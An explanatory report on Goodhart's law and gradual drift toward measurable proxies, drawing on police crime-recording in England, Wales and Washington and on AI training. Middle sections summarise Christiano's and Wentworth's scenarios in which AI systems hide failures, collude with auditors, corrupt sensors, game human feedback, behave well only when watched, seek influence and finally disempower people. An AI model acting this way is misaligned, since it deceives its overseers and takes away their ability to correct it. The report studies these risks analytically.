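# Correcting measurable failures versus drifting toward what can be measured

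## Proxies, correction and what makes a good hard to measure

Many accounts of the danger from artificial intelligence (AI) center on a sudden event, such as a system escaping human control or helping a terrorist build a weapon. In another account, the harm is gradual. People stay in charge and fix each failure they notice, while AI systems become extremely good at producing whatever people can measure. Over years or decades, society moves toward outcomes that score well on those measures and away from things people value but don't measure. This report calls those things unmeasured goods and the slow movement away from them drift.

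Optimists reply that AI may improve measurement itself, so that fewer goods go untracked. They add that neglected goods may eventually get attention, because people tend to notice and complain when they lose something they care about. Both the worry and these replies draw on an older literature, mostly from economics and social policy, about institutions that use numbers to guide their decisions. The example of a police force whose superiors judge it by reported crime can introduce most of the ideas. It also appears on the AI researcher Paul Christiano's list of easy and hard goals.

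### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Suppose a city government wants its residents to be safe from crime. It cannot observe safety, so it counts the crimes that the police record each month and promotes the commanders whose totals fall. The total is a proxy, something the city can measure in place of what people care about. A University of Bonn (2023) interview with Oliver Braganza, who studies how proxies fail, introduces indicators as attempts to capture "some complex underlying reality". Using proxies is not wrong in itself. *Against proxy*, a philosophical paper about when maximizing proxies leads to bad outcomes, grants that they let people make decisions when the true values are too complicated to measure. Without crime figures, the city would have to rely on anecdotes and headlines, which are not much better.

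Police commanders can lower the number of recorded burglaries by preventing burglaries, but it is easier to turn complainants away at the front desk or write up a burglary as lost property. Once promotions depend on that number, a fall in it is weaker evidence of safety than it was before.

The British economist Charles Goodhart made the general point in a 1975 paper on monetary policy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes him as writing that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Most people now know Goodhart's law in a looser version, which *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) credits to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A measure that becomes a target does tend to stop being a good one, but the looser version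 is too strong if taken literally, because plenty of targets keep some of their value as measures.

Campbell's law, named after the American social scientist Donald Campbell, is closely related to Goodhart's law and arguably older. It says that the more an indicator influences social decisions, the more people will try to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". The second effect is easy to overlook. An auditor can in principle correct falsified crime records, but that doesn't undo the distortion of police work itself. For example, a detective whose force is judged by its share of solved crimes has a reason to offer a burglar leniency in return for confessions to other burglaries, whether or not he committed them.

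Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms by which a proxy can diverge from its goal. Of these, the regressional, extremal and adversarial mechanisms bear most directly on drift.

Regressional Goodhart is plain statistics. Write G for the true improvement in safety, M for the recorded improvement, and let M = G + ε, where ε is random error. Whoever picks the force with the highest M picks partly for high G and partly for a lucky ε. If G and ε are independent and normally distributed around zero, the expected true improvement of a force with score m is

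E[G | M = m] = m · σ_G² / (σ_G² + σ_ε²),

where σ_G² and σ_ε² are the variances of the goal and the error. With equal variances, a force that looks 20 points better than average is, on expectation, 10 points better. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that no inexact metric can avoid this. It is also fairly benign, because the force with the best score is still a better bet than one drawn at random. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of agents that are part of the world they act in, compares it to drafting a basketball team on height alone and regards it as the easiest variety to beat: a statistician who knows the size of the error can simply discount the scores.

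Extremal Goodhart is harder to discount. It occurs when optimizing the proxy pushes the system outside the range in which the proxy and the goal were observed to go together. A police force that cuts recorded burglary by five per cent has probably done some good police work, but one that cuts it by ninety per cent in a year has more likely stopped taking reports. Data from ordinary years don't show how recorded burglary relates to actual burglary at that extreme. *Embedded Agency* notes that the change can be abrupt as a system scales up, which makes it hard to anticipate. This is one reason the subject matters for AI, which adds a great deal of optimizing power, and the size of a Goodhart effect depends on how much of that power is directed at the proxy.

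Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own goals. The city wants safety, but the commander wants promotion and knows which number the city will look at. The usual parable is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed cobras. The second party often works through the remaining mechanism, causal Goodhart, in which an intervention breaks the link between metric and goal. For example, a commander who rewrites a report changes M but not G.

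In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak version of the law, in which pushing the measure too far does nothing for the goal, from a strong version, in which it damages the goal. They prove that the difference depends on the tails of the distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal. When the distribution has a long tail, very large discrepancies are rare but still likely enough that a search for the highest score will tend to find them. An argument that pursuing a measure causes harm therefore needs either the strong version or a separate reason, such as that effort spent on the measure leaves less for everything else.

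### The correction loop

In practice, somebody notices when officers refuse to take complaints. Residents tell a newspaper, the story checks out, and the city adds a victim survey in which interviewers ask a random sample of households what crimes they have suffered, whether or not they went to the police. Turning people away then no longer improves every number the city looks at, and a widening gap between the survey and the police figures is a sign that officers are doing it again.

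The refusals were a visible failure, meaning one that the people able to correct it could see and trace to its cause. The correction loop is the cycle of seeing a failure, changing the measure or the rules, and carrying on. The loop worked here largely because the survey was an independent check, meaning evidence about the outcome that comes neither from the system being judged nor from one that shares its errors.

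England and Wales have both kinds of figure, and their recent history illustrates what the loop can do. In 2014 the police inspectorate, then called HMIC, examined crime recording in all 43 territorial forces, which HMIC's *Crime-recording* (2014) describes as its most extensive inspection of the subject. After checking more than 8,000 reports of crime, it estimated that police failed to record 19 per cent of reported crimes, or over 800,000 a year, according to HMIC's *Victims let down by poor crime-recording*. The failure rate was highest for the most harmful crimes, and Professional Security's *Recording crime unacceptably bad* gives it as over a quarter for sexual offences and a third for violent crime. Pressure from above was partly responsible. In an online survey of 8,600 officers and staff, a fifth had felt pressure within the past six months not to record certain crimes, Channel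 4 News (2014) reported.

Also in 2014, after its own assessment, the statistics regulator withdrew the official accreditation of the police figures because the underlying data might not be reliable. The inspectorate has regularly audited each force's crime recording since that year. It estimated that recording accuracy, excluding fraud, rose from 80.5 per cent in 2014 to 92.4 per cent by the end of its 2021–22 programme. These estimates come from the Office for Statistics Regulation's *The quality of police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales* (2024). All nine forces that the regulator spoke to for that review said the inspections had been instrumental. This is a real success, and it counts against the view that repeated repair is futile.

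The repair also created a new target. Several people told the regulator that some forces, wary of the inspectors (by now HMICFRS), had adopted the attitude "better record a crime in case HMICFRS fails us". Forces that once gained by under-recording now gain by over-recording, and the inspectorate estimates that several do so. The Home Office also keeps revising the rules for what counts as a crime, and each revision makes it harder to tell whether a rise in the figures reflects more crime or a change in recording. Repairs to the system continue, and *Improving the quality of fraud and computer misuse statistics* (2025) is a government plan to mend another part of it. Researchers who study what *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) calls proxy failure refer to this kind of cycle as "the proxy treadmill".

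The survey has gaps too. It includes crimes that nobody reported, but it covers only some types of crime, and only those against people aged 16 and over who live in households, as the Scottish Police Authority explains in its *SPA Freedom of Information response on accredited crime statistics* (2024). It therefore misses crimes against people who sleep on the street. It also misses murders, because the victims can't be interviewed. Independent checks need upkeep as well. The survey lost its accreditation for a time because too few people were answering, and had regained it when the Scottish Police Authority wrote *England and Wales*, a later note. A check may also reveal a problem without explaining it. In 2023 statisticians found that the police figures and the survey were diverging, and at the time of its review the Office for Statistics Regulation still described the reasons as unclear.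 Until someone finds the cause, the divergence does not qualify as a visible failure, even if it is easy to see on a graph.

Surfacing, the process by which an unmeasured harm becomes known, attributed and acted on, can be slow even in a closely watched city such as Washington, D.C. *Getting the crime rate down*, a study from the 1970s, examined the city's crime data for the effects of political pressure. In May 2026 the police department put thirteen of its members on leave after an internal investigation into the manipulation of crime data (Lybrand, 2026, *13 DC police officers placed on leave*). Republicans in Congress accused a former chief of pressing officers to alter figures; she denied it, and Democrats called the congressional investigation an assault on reality. In July the city's inspector general described a "prolonged, systemic breakdown" of controls in data from 2015 through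 2025, though without indicating fraud or intent (Fields, 2026, *Washington crime stats system experienced a 'systemic breakdown' of internal controls*). The problem took up to a decade to become known, and its attribution is still in dispute.

Both numbers also have a larger omission, which more accurate recording would not fix. Even if the city recorded every crime and its survey reached everyone, it could improve both numbers by searching every young man in the poorer districts twice a week. Crime might well fall, but the city could not tell from either number whether those districts were better places to live.

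The same loop occurs in the training of AI systems. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Typically, people compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and training then adjusts the first model toward answers with high predicted ratings. The predicted rating is a proxy for being helpful and correct. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes one way this could go wrong. If long answers tend to be good because informative answers run long, the reward model may learn to score length, and training for a higher score then produces longer answers that are no better. Developers who notice the padding can correct it by gathering new ratings, changing the instructions to raters and training again. This does not correct errors that raters cannot detect,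 because the new ratings will reward those errors just as the old ones did.

### Four properties that make a good hard to measure

Some unmeasured goods are easy to add to a measure once someone thinks of them, as unreported burglary was. Others are harder to add, and four properties explain much of the difficulty. A single good can have several of them.

Delay means that the effects come years after the action. In education, the standard example, people want schools to prepare children for work and for a satisfying life. Those results come decades later, too late to guide the teacher, so schools use grades and graduation rates instead. Manheim points out that when outcomes fall outside the period that can be measured, we may not know how intermediate measures relate to the final goal, and he cites evidence that college grades and completion track long-term outcomes poorly. Testing the relationship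 takes as long as the effect does, and by then the schools may have changed. Similarly, when a police officer keeps a twelve-year-old out of a gang, the benefit shows up years later, in another commander's figures.

A good is diffuse when it consists of small effects on many people. Suppose the police force ends its evening foot patrols, and each of a million residents feels slightly less at ease walking home. The total loss may be large, but counting events such as complaints would miss it, because no single resident has lost enough to file one. A survey can help, but even one question about one policy may need a very large sample. By a common rule of thumb, a reasonable chance of detecting a difference between two groups requires about 16σ²/d² people in each, where d is the size of the difference and σ is the standard deviation of the answers. If the change in unease is a fiftieth of a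 standard deviation, each group needs about 40,000 people.

Prevention is hard to measure because its value lies in what did not happen. A burglary deterred by a passing patrol leaves no victim and no record. The city wants to know how many crimes the patrol prevented, but it can count only the crimes that still occurred. Washington's homicides illustrate the difficulty, and they are a good series to use because a killing is hard to record as a less serious crime. *Top DC police brass on leave after crime stat controversy*, from Straight Arrow News, gives 274 homicides in 2023, 187 in 2024 and 128 in 2025. That is decent evidence that serious violence fell, whatever was happening to the other crime figures, but poor evidence of who deserves the credit. The federal government took over the city's policing in August 2025, so the takeover cannot have caused the drop of 87 in 2024. The further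 drop of 59 in 2025 could owe something to the takeover, to the local police, or to whatever was already driving the decline. Dividing the credit requires an estimate of how many homicides there would have been in 2025 under different policing. Comparison with other cities, the method used in *Getting the crime rate down*, provides such an estimate, but it is reliable only to the extent that the cities are alike.

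The last property, contestedness, is disagreement over what counts as success. Manheim lists life satisfaction, fitness for the job market, intellectual curiosity and informed citizenship among the aims of education, and observes that they often conflict. When they do, there may be no metric that fits all of them. Crime counts can be contested too. If a man stalked a former partner and then assaulted her, the rules in England and Wales required police to record two crimes from 2017, but since 2023 they have required only one. Police forces told the Office for Statistics Regulation that the return to a single entry was sensible and overdue, while the regulator also heard concerns that it would obscure patterns of domestic abuse. The two sides want the count for different purposes, and whoever sets the rule chooses between them, though the choice usually isn't obvious.

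### Not yet, too costly, or not at all

"Unmeasured" covers three situations that are worth keeping apart, since much of the disagreement about drift is over which of them applies.

Some goods are unmeasured only because nobody has decided to measure them. Before the 2014 inspection, no one had audited crime recording on that scale, although the method (taking a sample of reports and checking whether each became a crime record) was simple.

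Other goods are costly to measure. Only the inspectorate audits whether police have recorded the right crime, and for most forces nobody knows how accurate the records are between inspections. Continuous auditing is possible but takes more people than anyone has been willing to pay for. Most diffuse goods are also costly to measure. Cheap machine labour should make the greatest difference for goods like these, and a growing number of forces already use automated tools to check their records. The Office for Statistics Regulation welcomes the tools but warns that forces may come to rely on them and fail to deal with the causes of bad data.

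Some goods may not be measurable even in principle, but there are fewer plausible candidates than people claim. One is a single score for a contested good. A city can measure how many searches its police conduct, how many crimes occur and how residents feel about each, but no measurement can determine how to weight them in a total. Another is the effect of an unrepeatable event. A city can estimate the effect of patrols by randomizing them across streets, so much of the difficulty of learning what would have happened otherwise is a matter of resources. But it cannot rerun 2025 without the federal takeover. Inferring that a good is unimportant because it cannot be measured is the McNamara fallacy.

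Delay doesn't fit neatly into any of the three groups. A delayed good can be measured in principle, perhaps even cheaply, but only once the result can no longer affect the decision. Someone who expects AI to solve the problem of proxies will tend to place most neglected goods in the first two groups, where more attention and cheaper labour ought to help. Someone who expects drift can concede nearly all of that, because their case holds if a few important goods are contested, unrepeatable or measured too late to inform decisions.

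## The argument that correction ends in drift

The best-known case for drift is Part I of Paul Christiano's March 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, which he offered as an alternative to the stereotype of a malicious AI that takes its makers by surprise. It assumes that people have failed at intent alignment, so they can't reliably build AI that tries to do what its operators want. Christiano tells the argument as a story, but it depends on five premises.

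1. Trial and error works for goals that people can measure over short periods. Other goals require an understanding of why an action will turn out well.
2. Machine learning widens the gap between the two kinds of goal, because it can try far more strategies, and search through far more possible actions, than people can.
3. When a proxy and its goal come apart, people notice, improve the proxy and ban the worst abuses. This works for a while.
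4. As the world grows more complex, repair becomes too hard for human reasoning. People then leave repair to trial and error as well, which needs a measurable target of its own.
5. Eventually, millions of systems pursuing simple goals collectively resist any large repair.

If all five hold, easily measured goals end up steering society in place of human intentions about the future.

Christiano illustrates premise 1 with a voter called Bob. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading people like him and keep the ones that work. Trial and error isn't available to someone helping Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no result comes soon enough to show whether the help was any good. Data still matter, but the person helping Bob has to understand what they mean.

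One objection to premise 2 in the comments was that it's unclear why AI would make things worse, since organizations have always favored what is easy to measure and a generally intelligent machine should be able to pursue hard-to-measure goals too. Christiano agreed that a bias toward easy goals isn't a necessary feature of AI. He was describing machine learning as people practice it, which largely means trying many things and doing more of what works. Premise 2 is therefore a claim about a family of training methods, and better methods could make it false.

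### The handover of repair

The argument depends most on premise 4, the handover of repair to trial and error. The first three premises describe something close to the present. The city that added a victim survey to its police figures has already gone through what they describe, and it is better off than before. Resistance to large repairs is familiar too. As long as people can tell a good repair from a bad one, that resistance is a form of lobbying, and reformers sometimes defeat it.

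When the city added its survey, somebody understood why it would help, without having to try a thousand statistical systems first. But suppose crime recording has become too intricate for any official to follow, and the city asks an AI system to redesign it every year. The city keeps the redesigns that lead to the fewest complaints of manipulation. A design that prevents manipulation would do well on this test, but so would one that makes manipulation harder to discover. The city could add a check for hidden manipulation, but a check chosen in the same way would have the same weakness.

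*What failure looks like* covers this step in one sentence, which allows that the new target may cover a longer period than the old one. The sentence makes at least two disputable claims. The first is that complexity will exceed human reasoning even with AI to help, which Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, doubted. The second is that automated repair must aim at something easy to measure. That follows only if developers cannot train the repairing system to pursue what people want, and Christiano assumed at the outset that they cannot. Part I therefore argues about what would happen if intent alignment failed, and gives little reason to think it will fail.

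### Four institutions

Christiano applies the argument to corporations, investors, police and legislation. Corporations deliver value to consumers as measured by profit, but eventually most of that profit comes from manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. Investors in these companies try to use their growing profits to affect the world, but their advisers manipulate them into believing they have succeeded. Police reduce complaints and increase people's reported sense of security, but eventually they do this by hiding their failures, suppressing complaints and coercing citizens. Legislation seems to address real problems, but eventually it keeps up that appearance by making people less able to perceive them.

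The premises do not fully explain these examples. If easy goals merely advance faster than hard ones, the result is neglect, with profits growing faster than whatever they were supposed to indicate. Theft and coercion are active damage, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the strong version of Goodhart's law, and that damage needs a separate explanation. Christiano had given one in earlier writing about AI systems that people judge through sensors. What reaches a sensor is far less constrained than the state of the world, so a good appearance is often easier to produce than a good result. This explanation is plausible for police complaints but less plausible for bread, which customers judge by eating it.

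In each of the essay's examples, optimization also damages the means of correction, though the essay doesn't say so explicitly. Captured regulators don't change the rules, and residents whose complaints have no effect can't alert the city. Investors and voters with a false picture of the world have no reason to ask for anything different.

Christiano adds that there may be no single point at which most people agree that things have gone wrong. In his scenario, people really do get richer for a while. Many vaguely sense that something is off, but their pushes for reform are badly aimed, and a state that slows down soon falls behind economically and militarily. Educated observers disagree in good faith about whether the purposes that AI systems serve are any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. This is a believable account of a slow loss, but it makes the argument hard to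 test, because people in a society that was doing fine would see no such point either. Telling the two cases apart would take an independent check, and few would be left if Christiano is right that the work of repair gets handed over.

### A competent society that still fails

In April 2021 Christiano published a story depicting the handover. He made society more competent than he expected it to be and alignment somewhat harder, and guessed that the story lay at about the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. He used it to test whether good repairs could still lead to disaster and did not mean it as a forecast.

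In the story, AI systems run factories, design robots, manage investments and plan for war. People can no longer evaluate a factory design or an investment argument, so they judge them by results, such as whether their account balances rise and their cities survive war games. The early failures are visible. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report an excellent quarter with no revenue behind it. In one war game, the defending drones let the enemy take a city after finding that they could corrupt the communications so that everything there looked fine.

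Each failure gets a sensible repair. Developers penalize advisers for frauds that come to light later, which teaches the systems to avoid anything that people will eventually recognize as fraud. Corrected audits replace the originals and carry a heavy penalty. Satellites and other sensors back up the communications, and a hundred cameras watch for tampering with any one of them. When untraceable drones threaten to steal, kidnap and extort, new regulations make it possible to trace attacks to the drones' owners. People know the regulations work because nobody is dying, but they don't really understand how.

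For a time people can still shut everything down while experts work out what is going on, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant. They also have AI watchdogs, whose warnings lead to real reforms at first. Later, people can't tell sound warnings from bogus ones. Ordinary AI auditors report no problem. Auditors trained to be more skeptical always report a problem but can never demonstrate it in terms a person would understand, and people stop paying attention to either. Finally the AI systems take over the sensors, kill or disempower the people who might have intervened, and fill the records with good news, so none of this appears in any report.

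The story begins with drift, as people slowly lose independent checks when machines come to build the cameras, carry the data and assess the warnings, but it ends abruptly. Christiano also explains why people can't solve the problem by adding more sensors. They can use existing sensors to design new ones, but the design process still optimizes something they can already measure. A real improvement requires someone to recognize a good idea or a real danger, and that step stays slow while the automated world speeds up.

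One reader asked why none of the AIs doing inspections would expose the plot to earn a reward. Christiano replied that if such systems could explain the danger comprehensibly, people would train them to do so. The story therefore depends on a plan that does not look clearly bad to people even after someone has pointed out every catch, which he called one of the big ways the story was more pessimistic than his default view. It also depends on rapid change. He guessed that going from a somewhat strange world to one that AI has transformed beyond recognition would take 3 to 30 years, and he built the story around 3. He thought it would be significantly less frightening with much more time, because people could solve the problems as they arose.

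### What Christiano expected, and what he kept apart

Christiano told commenters on the 2019 essay that his median expectation was that people would solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. If they failed, his median expectation was that they would still solve enough of the problem to avoid the most overt failures, such as AI systems killing people, for what would feel like a long time. Part I thus describes a failure by fairly capable people, an outcome he considered less likely than success.

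He also conceded that Part I was misleading about time, because the period in which people are losing their ability to steer could look brief to an outside observer. If people have surrounded the sun with solar collectors by 2050, he wrote, it isn't clear that anyone will care what happened in 2048 and 2049. He focused on that period because it was the last in which anyone could have acted. A two-year drift is a very different problem from a fifty-year one because it leaves little time for neglected harms to surface. Carl Shulman, another commenter, thought the in-between state was too unstable to last.

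Part II of *What failure looks like* concerns AI systems that seek influence. Training selects whatever performs well, and a system that seeks influence has a reason to perform well because that is how it gains influence. In the police example, a system of the Part I kind suppresses complaints because its developers trained it to reduce them. A system of the Part II kind might handle every complaint impeccably until it could safely ignore the police chief. Better measures are a natural remedy for the first system, but the second would do well on those measures too.

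Christiano admits that there is no clean line between a proxy that has broken down completely and a system that isn't pursuing the proxy at all. He later wrote that he regarded catastrophic versions of Part I as a form of misaligned power-seeking, which he saw as the main way the problem gets locked in. He thought that without such power-seeking, the difficulty of using AI for slow, hard-to-measure tasks such as improving governance was more a missed opportunity than a threat to humanity's survival. On this later view, people could lose a great deal through drift alone and still be able to change course.

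### Repairs that hide problems

The AI researcher John Wentworth is more pessimistic. His essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* quotes much of Part I and places it among other ways correction can break down. He calls the correction loop iterative design, and it works in most technical fields. If it also works for aligning AI, he reasons, humanity probably survives, so anyone who wants to reduce the risk should study the cases where it doesn't. Wentworth looks for failures that don't depend on either of the two explanations that were already popular, a sudden jump in AI capabilities and AI that deliberately deceives its overseers.

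One example is a software executive who wants fewer errors and pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on his dashboard. The developers make the software fail silently. Some bugs probably do get fixed, but customers are no better off at first, and their experience probably gets worse over time as undetected problems pile up. Wentworth thinks RLHF has the same defect, because it also rewards errors that raters miss. In one real case, developers used human feedback to teach a system to grasp a ball, and it learned to hold its hand in front of the ball so that it looked to the observer like a grasp. A system doesn't need great intelligence to learn such a trick, because training keeps whatever behavior scores well.

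In a later talk in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano treats the same problem as an open question. If developers penalize an AI system for wrecking the server it runs on, training might produce a system that doesn't do such things, or one that does them only when it expects to get away with it. He did not know which to expect, and he warned of "overfitting to the problems you're able to correct". He put the probability of the outcomes he described in the tens of percent rather than calling them very likely, and said that if the problem was real, clear experimental evidence would probably come first.

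How many failures repair hides depends partly on how hard it is to find a trick that nobody notices. A commenter on Christiano's essay imagined an AI system told to reduce crime figures that does so by lengthening the crime report form. Officials would quickly notice and patch this, and it would take many more rounds of patching before the system found a method they missed. The commenter found this reassuring because such methods are rare and hard to find. Wentworth sees the same patching as removing the methods people can see and leaving the ones they can't. Both descriptions are accurate. Wentworth's applies more as search becomes more powerful, because rare tricks become easier to find. Better inspection supports the commenter's view by making those tricks rarer.

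Other failures occur because people don't know what to look for. Wentworth imagines asking an AI for a cheap fusion generator that he can build in his garage. The design works as he hoped and he shares it, but someone later discovers that it converts easily into a bomb. He never thought to ask about that, and testing the generator as a power source would not have revealed it. When a harm takes decades to appear, as with leaded gasoline, even a test for the right harm detects it too late.

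Wentworth argues against relying on an AI to suggest the questions, using the example of a medieval lord who watches an enemy's technician run water through a heap of dung and mix the product with coal and brimstone. One adviser tells the lord that the powder will explode, and another says that the ritual lets people see distant places. The lord doesn't know enough to judge between them, and hearing them debate wouldn't help. He could try making the powder himself, but only by following a procedure he doesn't understand from an adviser he has no reason to trust. Choosing better advisers is no easier, because people outside a field have trouble telling good practitioners from bad ones.

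Wentworth considers the objection that the argument proves too much, since large organizations hide problems all the time and humanity has survived. He replies that twentieth-century capabilities made it hard to wipe out the species. That may answer the objection as it applies to extinction, but it is a weaker defense of the claim about drift. Many organizations have hidden problems that later came out and led to reform, even if, as he notes, this usually took a disaster.

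### Whether correction works by degrees

Richard Ngo, also an AI researcher, objected in the comments that Wentworth had set up a false dichotomy between worlds where iterative design works and worlds where it fails. RLHF fixes some problems and hides others. Ngo preferred a continuous scale of how well correction works, with a threshold above which humanity survives. Better correction moves the world up the scale, but whether it can reach the threshold is an open question. He tended to think the threshold was within the range where RLHF helps, provided people did not overuse it.

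Wentworth answered that much correction happens without any help from alignment researchers. Customers complain, engineers log bugs, and companies pay people to test their products. He argued that extra research on correction matters only if these ordinary efforts would otherwise fall just short, which he thought very rare. Ngo pointed out that Wentworth had also put the probability that iterative design fails close to 1, so he was hardly describing two likely outcomes with an unlikely one between them. Wentworth agreed. He put nearly all the probability on failure, and nearly all of the remainder on ordinary correction being enough.

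This answer bears on how alignment researchers should spend their time, but it doesn't show that correction will fail. To argue that it will, Wentworth relied on his analogies and on the passages from Part I. Ngo found it odd to base near-certainty on Christiano, who considered the effect far less important than Wentworth did.

Ngo's scale fits drift better than a choice between success and failure, because drift has no obvious threshold, though survival may have one. A city that catches nine in ten manipulations of its crime figures will have better policing than a city that catches five in ten, but neither has simply succeeded or failed. Even a city that fixes nearly everything it notices could slowly get worse if each round of repair leaves a few lasting harms that nobody can see.

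## A simple model of repeated correction

A city that keeps repairing its measures may still end up worse off overall. That depends on how much the repairs gain and whether those gains can make up for losses that nobody sees. Economists and AI researchers have built mathematical models of this problem that are far simpler than Christiano's stories, which makes it easier to find the assumptions that turn a modest loss into a disaster.

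### Paying for one task out of two

An employer who can measure only part of a job has to decide how strongly to reward that part. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) discuss paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expect this to make teachers work harder, while opponents expect teachers to stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and writing so they can teach whatever the test covers. The standard models of the time gave the worker a single task, so they could represent only the supporters' argument.

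In the multitask model, a teacher divides effort between basic skills, t₁, and higher-order thinking, t₂. The school receives a benefit B(t₁, t₂) and the teacher bears a personal cost C(t₁, t₂). Tests give a noisy reading of t₁ and no information about t₂. The school pays a fixed salary plus a bonus α for each unit of measured t₁. If the teacher does some of both tasks, the best bonus is

α = (B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ² (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

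Here B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of slightly more effort on each task, C₁₁, C₁₂ and C₂₂ are the second derivatives of the cost, r is the teacher's aversion to risk, and σ² is the variance of the test's error. The denominator lowers the bonus when tests are noisy, because teachers dislike pay that depends on luck. The numerator is the school's net gain from more effort on basic skills, since each extra unit displaces C₁₂/C₂₂ units of the other teaching. Suppose an extra hour on basic skills is worth 3 and displaces half an hour of other teaching worth 4 an hour. The net gain is 3 − 2 = 1, which is also the right bonus if the test is perfectly accurate. A school that ignored the displaced half hour would pay 3.

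The best bonus depends heavily on the sign of C₁₂. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) defines tasks as substitutes when effort on one raises the marginal cost of effort on another, and as complements when it lowers that cost. If drilling grammar makes it easier to teach essay writing, a bonus for grammar improves both. If the two compete for the same hours, the bonus should be smaller, and the calculated value can even be negative. A teacher can always lower scores without effort, so when that value is negative, the school may do best to pay no bonus, however accurate the test.

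Holmstrom and Milgrom get the same answer for home remodeling. A homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not his courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. They assume that the job is worthless without the unmeasured part, that the builder will do a certain amount of work without a bonus, and that he doesn't mind how he divides his attention between the measured and unmeasured parts. On a fixed fee, he divides it as the homeowner asks. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, moves all his attention to punctuality and makes the job worthless. Real builders don't switch so abruptly, but the result may explain why homeowners rarely write such bonuses into contracts, while commercial clients, who can specify and check quality more easily, often do.

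Fast-food chains fit the theory too. Franchisees pay the chain at most 10 percent of sales and keep the rest, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically get no incentive pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that franchisees can safely have strong incentives because they also own the restaurant's long-term value. A salaried manager with strong incentives might neglect that value to raise this year's sales. This evidence is suggestive, since the two kinds of restaurant may differ in other ways.

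In the multitask model, an employer can therefore weaken the reward for the existing measure instead of adding another, or divide the work so that one person does the tasks with good measures and someone else does the rest. For example, a school could pay a bonus to a teacher of basic skills and a fixed salary to a teacher of creative writing. However, weakening the reward is useful only if the worker would still do decent work.

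### An optimizer with no goodwill

The robot in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) pursues only the objective a person gives it. The person cares about L attributes of the world and wants more of each. Because the attributes draw on shared resources, the robot eventually cannot raise one without lowering another. The objective is a proxy that can include only J of the attributes, where J is less than L, and the robot raises this proxy as far as the resources allow.

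Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but includes only revenue and engagement in the proxy. As the system optimizes the proxy, true value rises at first, then levels off and falls. This happens whichever two of the four attributes the designer includes.

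If the robot settles into a final state, every omitted attribute in that state is at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase a named attribute and score higher, so the state would not be final. The robot doesn't have to be hostile for this to happen. The result also doesn't show that the person is worse off, because the gains in the named attributes may outweigh the losses.

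Optimizing the proxy will push true value below any given level if two further conditions hold. First, for every u, the set of feasible states worth at least u must be compact (closed and bounded). Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns can produce this, because each extra unit of a named attribute eventually adds too little to make up for what the robot takes from elsewhere. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough, and how low depends on the level chosen for true value. The result holds for any choice of J attributes and any method of optimization.

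The condition about minimums is easy to overlook. "Without limit" fits parks less well than it fits trust between the police and a poor district, because a city can lose no more than all of its parks, while trust can turn into a serious harm, first hostility and then riots.

### Three goods and a budget of 12

A small example shows what repeated correction does when the omitted good can only disappear. Let a, b and c be the resources that a society devotes to three goods, with a + b + c = 12. Let true value be √a + √b + √c, so that each good has diminishing returns. The best split is 4, 4, 4, which gives a true value of 6.0.

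Suppose the society measures only a. An optimizer spends the whole budget on a, and true value falls to √12, or 3.46. People notice that b gets nothing and add √b to the proxy. The optimizer then splits the budget 6, 6, 0, which raises true value to 4.90. The correction recovers more than half of the loss, but c still gets nothing.

The budget might grow to 48 if AI made production much cheaper. With the same proxy, the split would then be 24, 24, 0 and true value would be 9.80. That is well above the original 6.0 but below the 12 that a balanced split would give. The society's true value exceeds its original level once the budget passes 18. At any budget, leaving out c keeps true value about 18 percent below what is attainable.

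The outcome is very different if true value is a × b × c.

| Situation | Split (a, b, c) | √a + √b + √c | a × b × c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, budget 12 | 4, 4, 4 | 6.00 | 64 |
| Proxy names a | 12, 0, 0 | 3.46 | 0 |
| Correction adds b | 6, 6, 0 | 4.90 | 0 |
| Same proxy, budget 48 | 24, 24, 0 | 9.80 | 0 |
| Balanced, budget 48 | 16, 16, 16 | 12.00 | 4,096 |

Every split that omits c is now worth 0, whatever the budget. The correction that added b achieves nothing, and neither does the growth.

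Optimists can point out that with square roots the correction helped and growth more than made up for the omission. People who expect drift can reply that c stayed at zero throughout, and that nobody has shown the square roots are the right column. Whether the omission is a loss or a disaster depends on whether the other goods can substitute for c. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which is 2 for the square roots and 1 for the product. Among the standard functions with constant elasticity, some value remains when a good is lost completely only if the elasticity is above 1.

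Substitution in value is different from substitution in effort, which C₁₂ described for the teacher. Drift does the most damage when an optimizer can easily move resources from one good to another but people cannot accept one in place of the other. Many neglected goods probably have partial substitutes. For example, a city that loses its evening foot patrols can install better street lighting. A working complaints system is harder to replace, because without it the city may not learn which other losses it needs to make up for.

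### How much goodwill is enough

The product column is less alarming if something keeps c above zero. With a budget of 48, if one unit of c remains and the other two goods split the rest equally, the product is about 552, far below 4,096 but well above the original 64.

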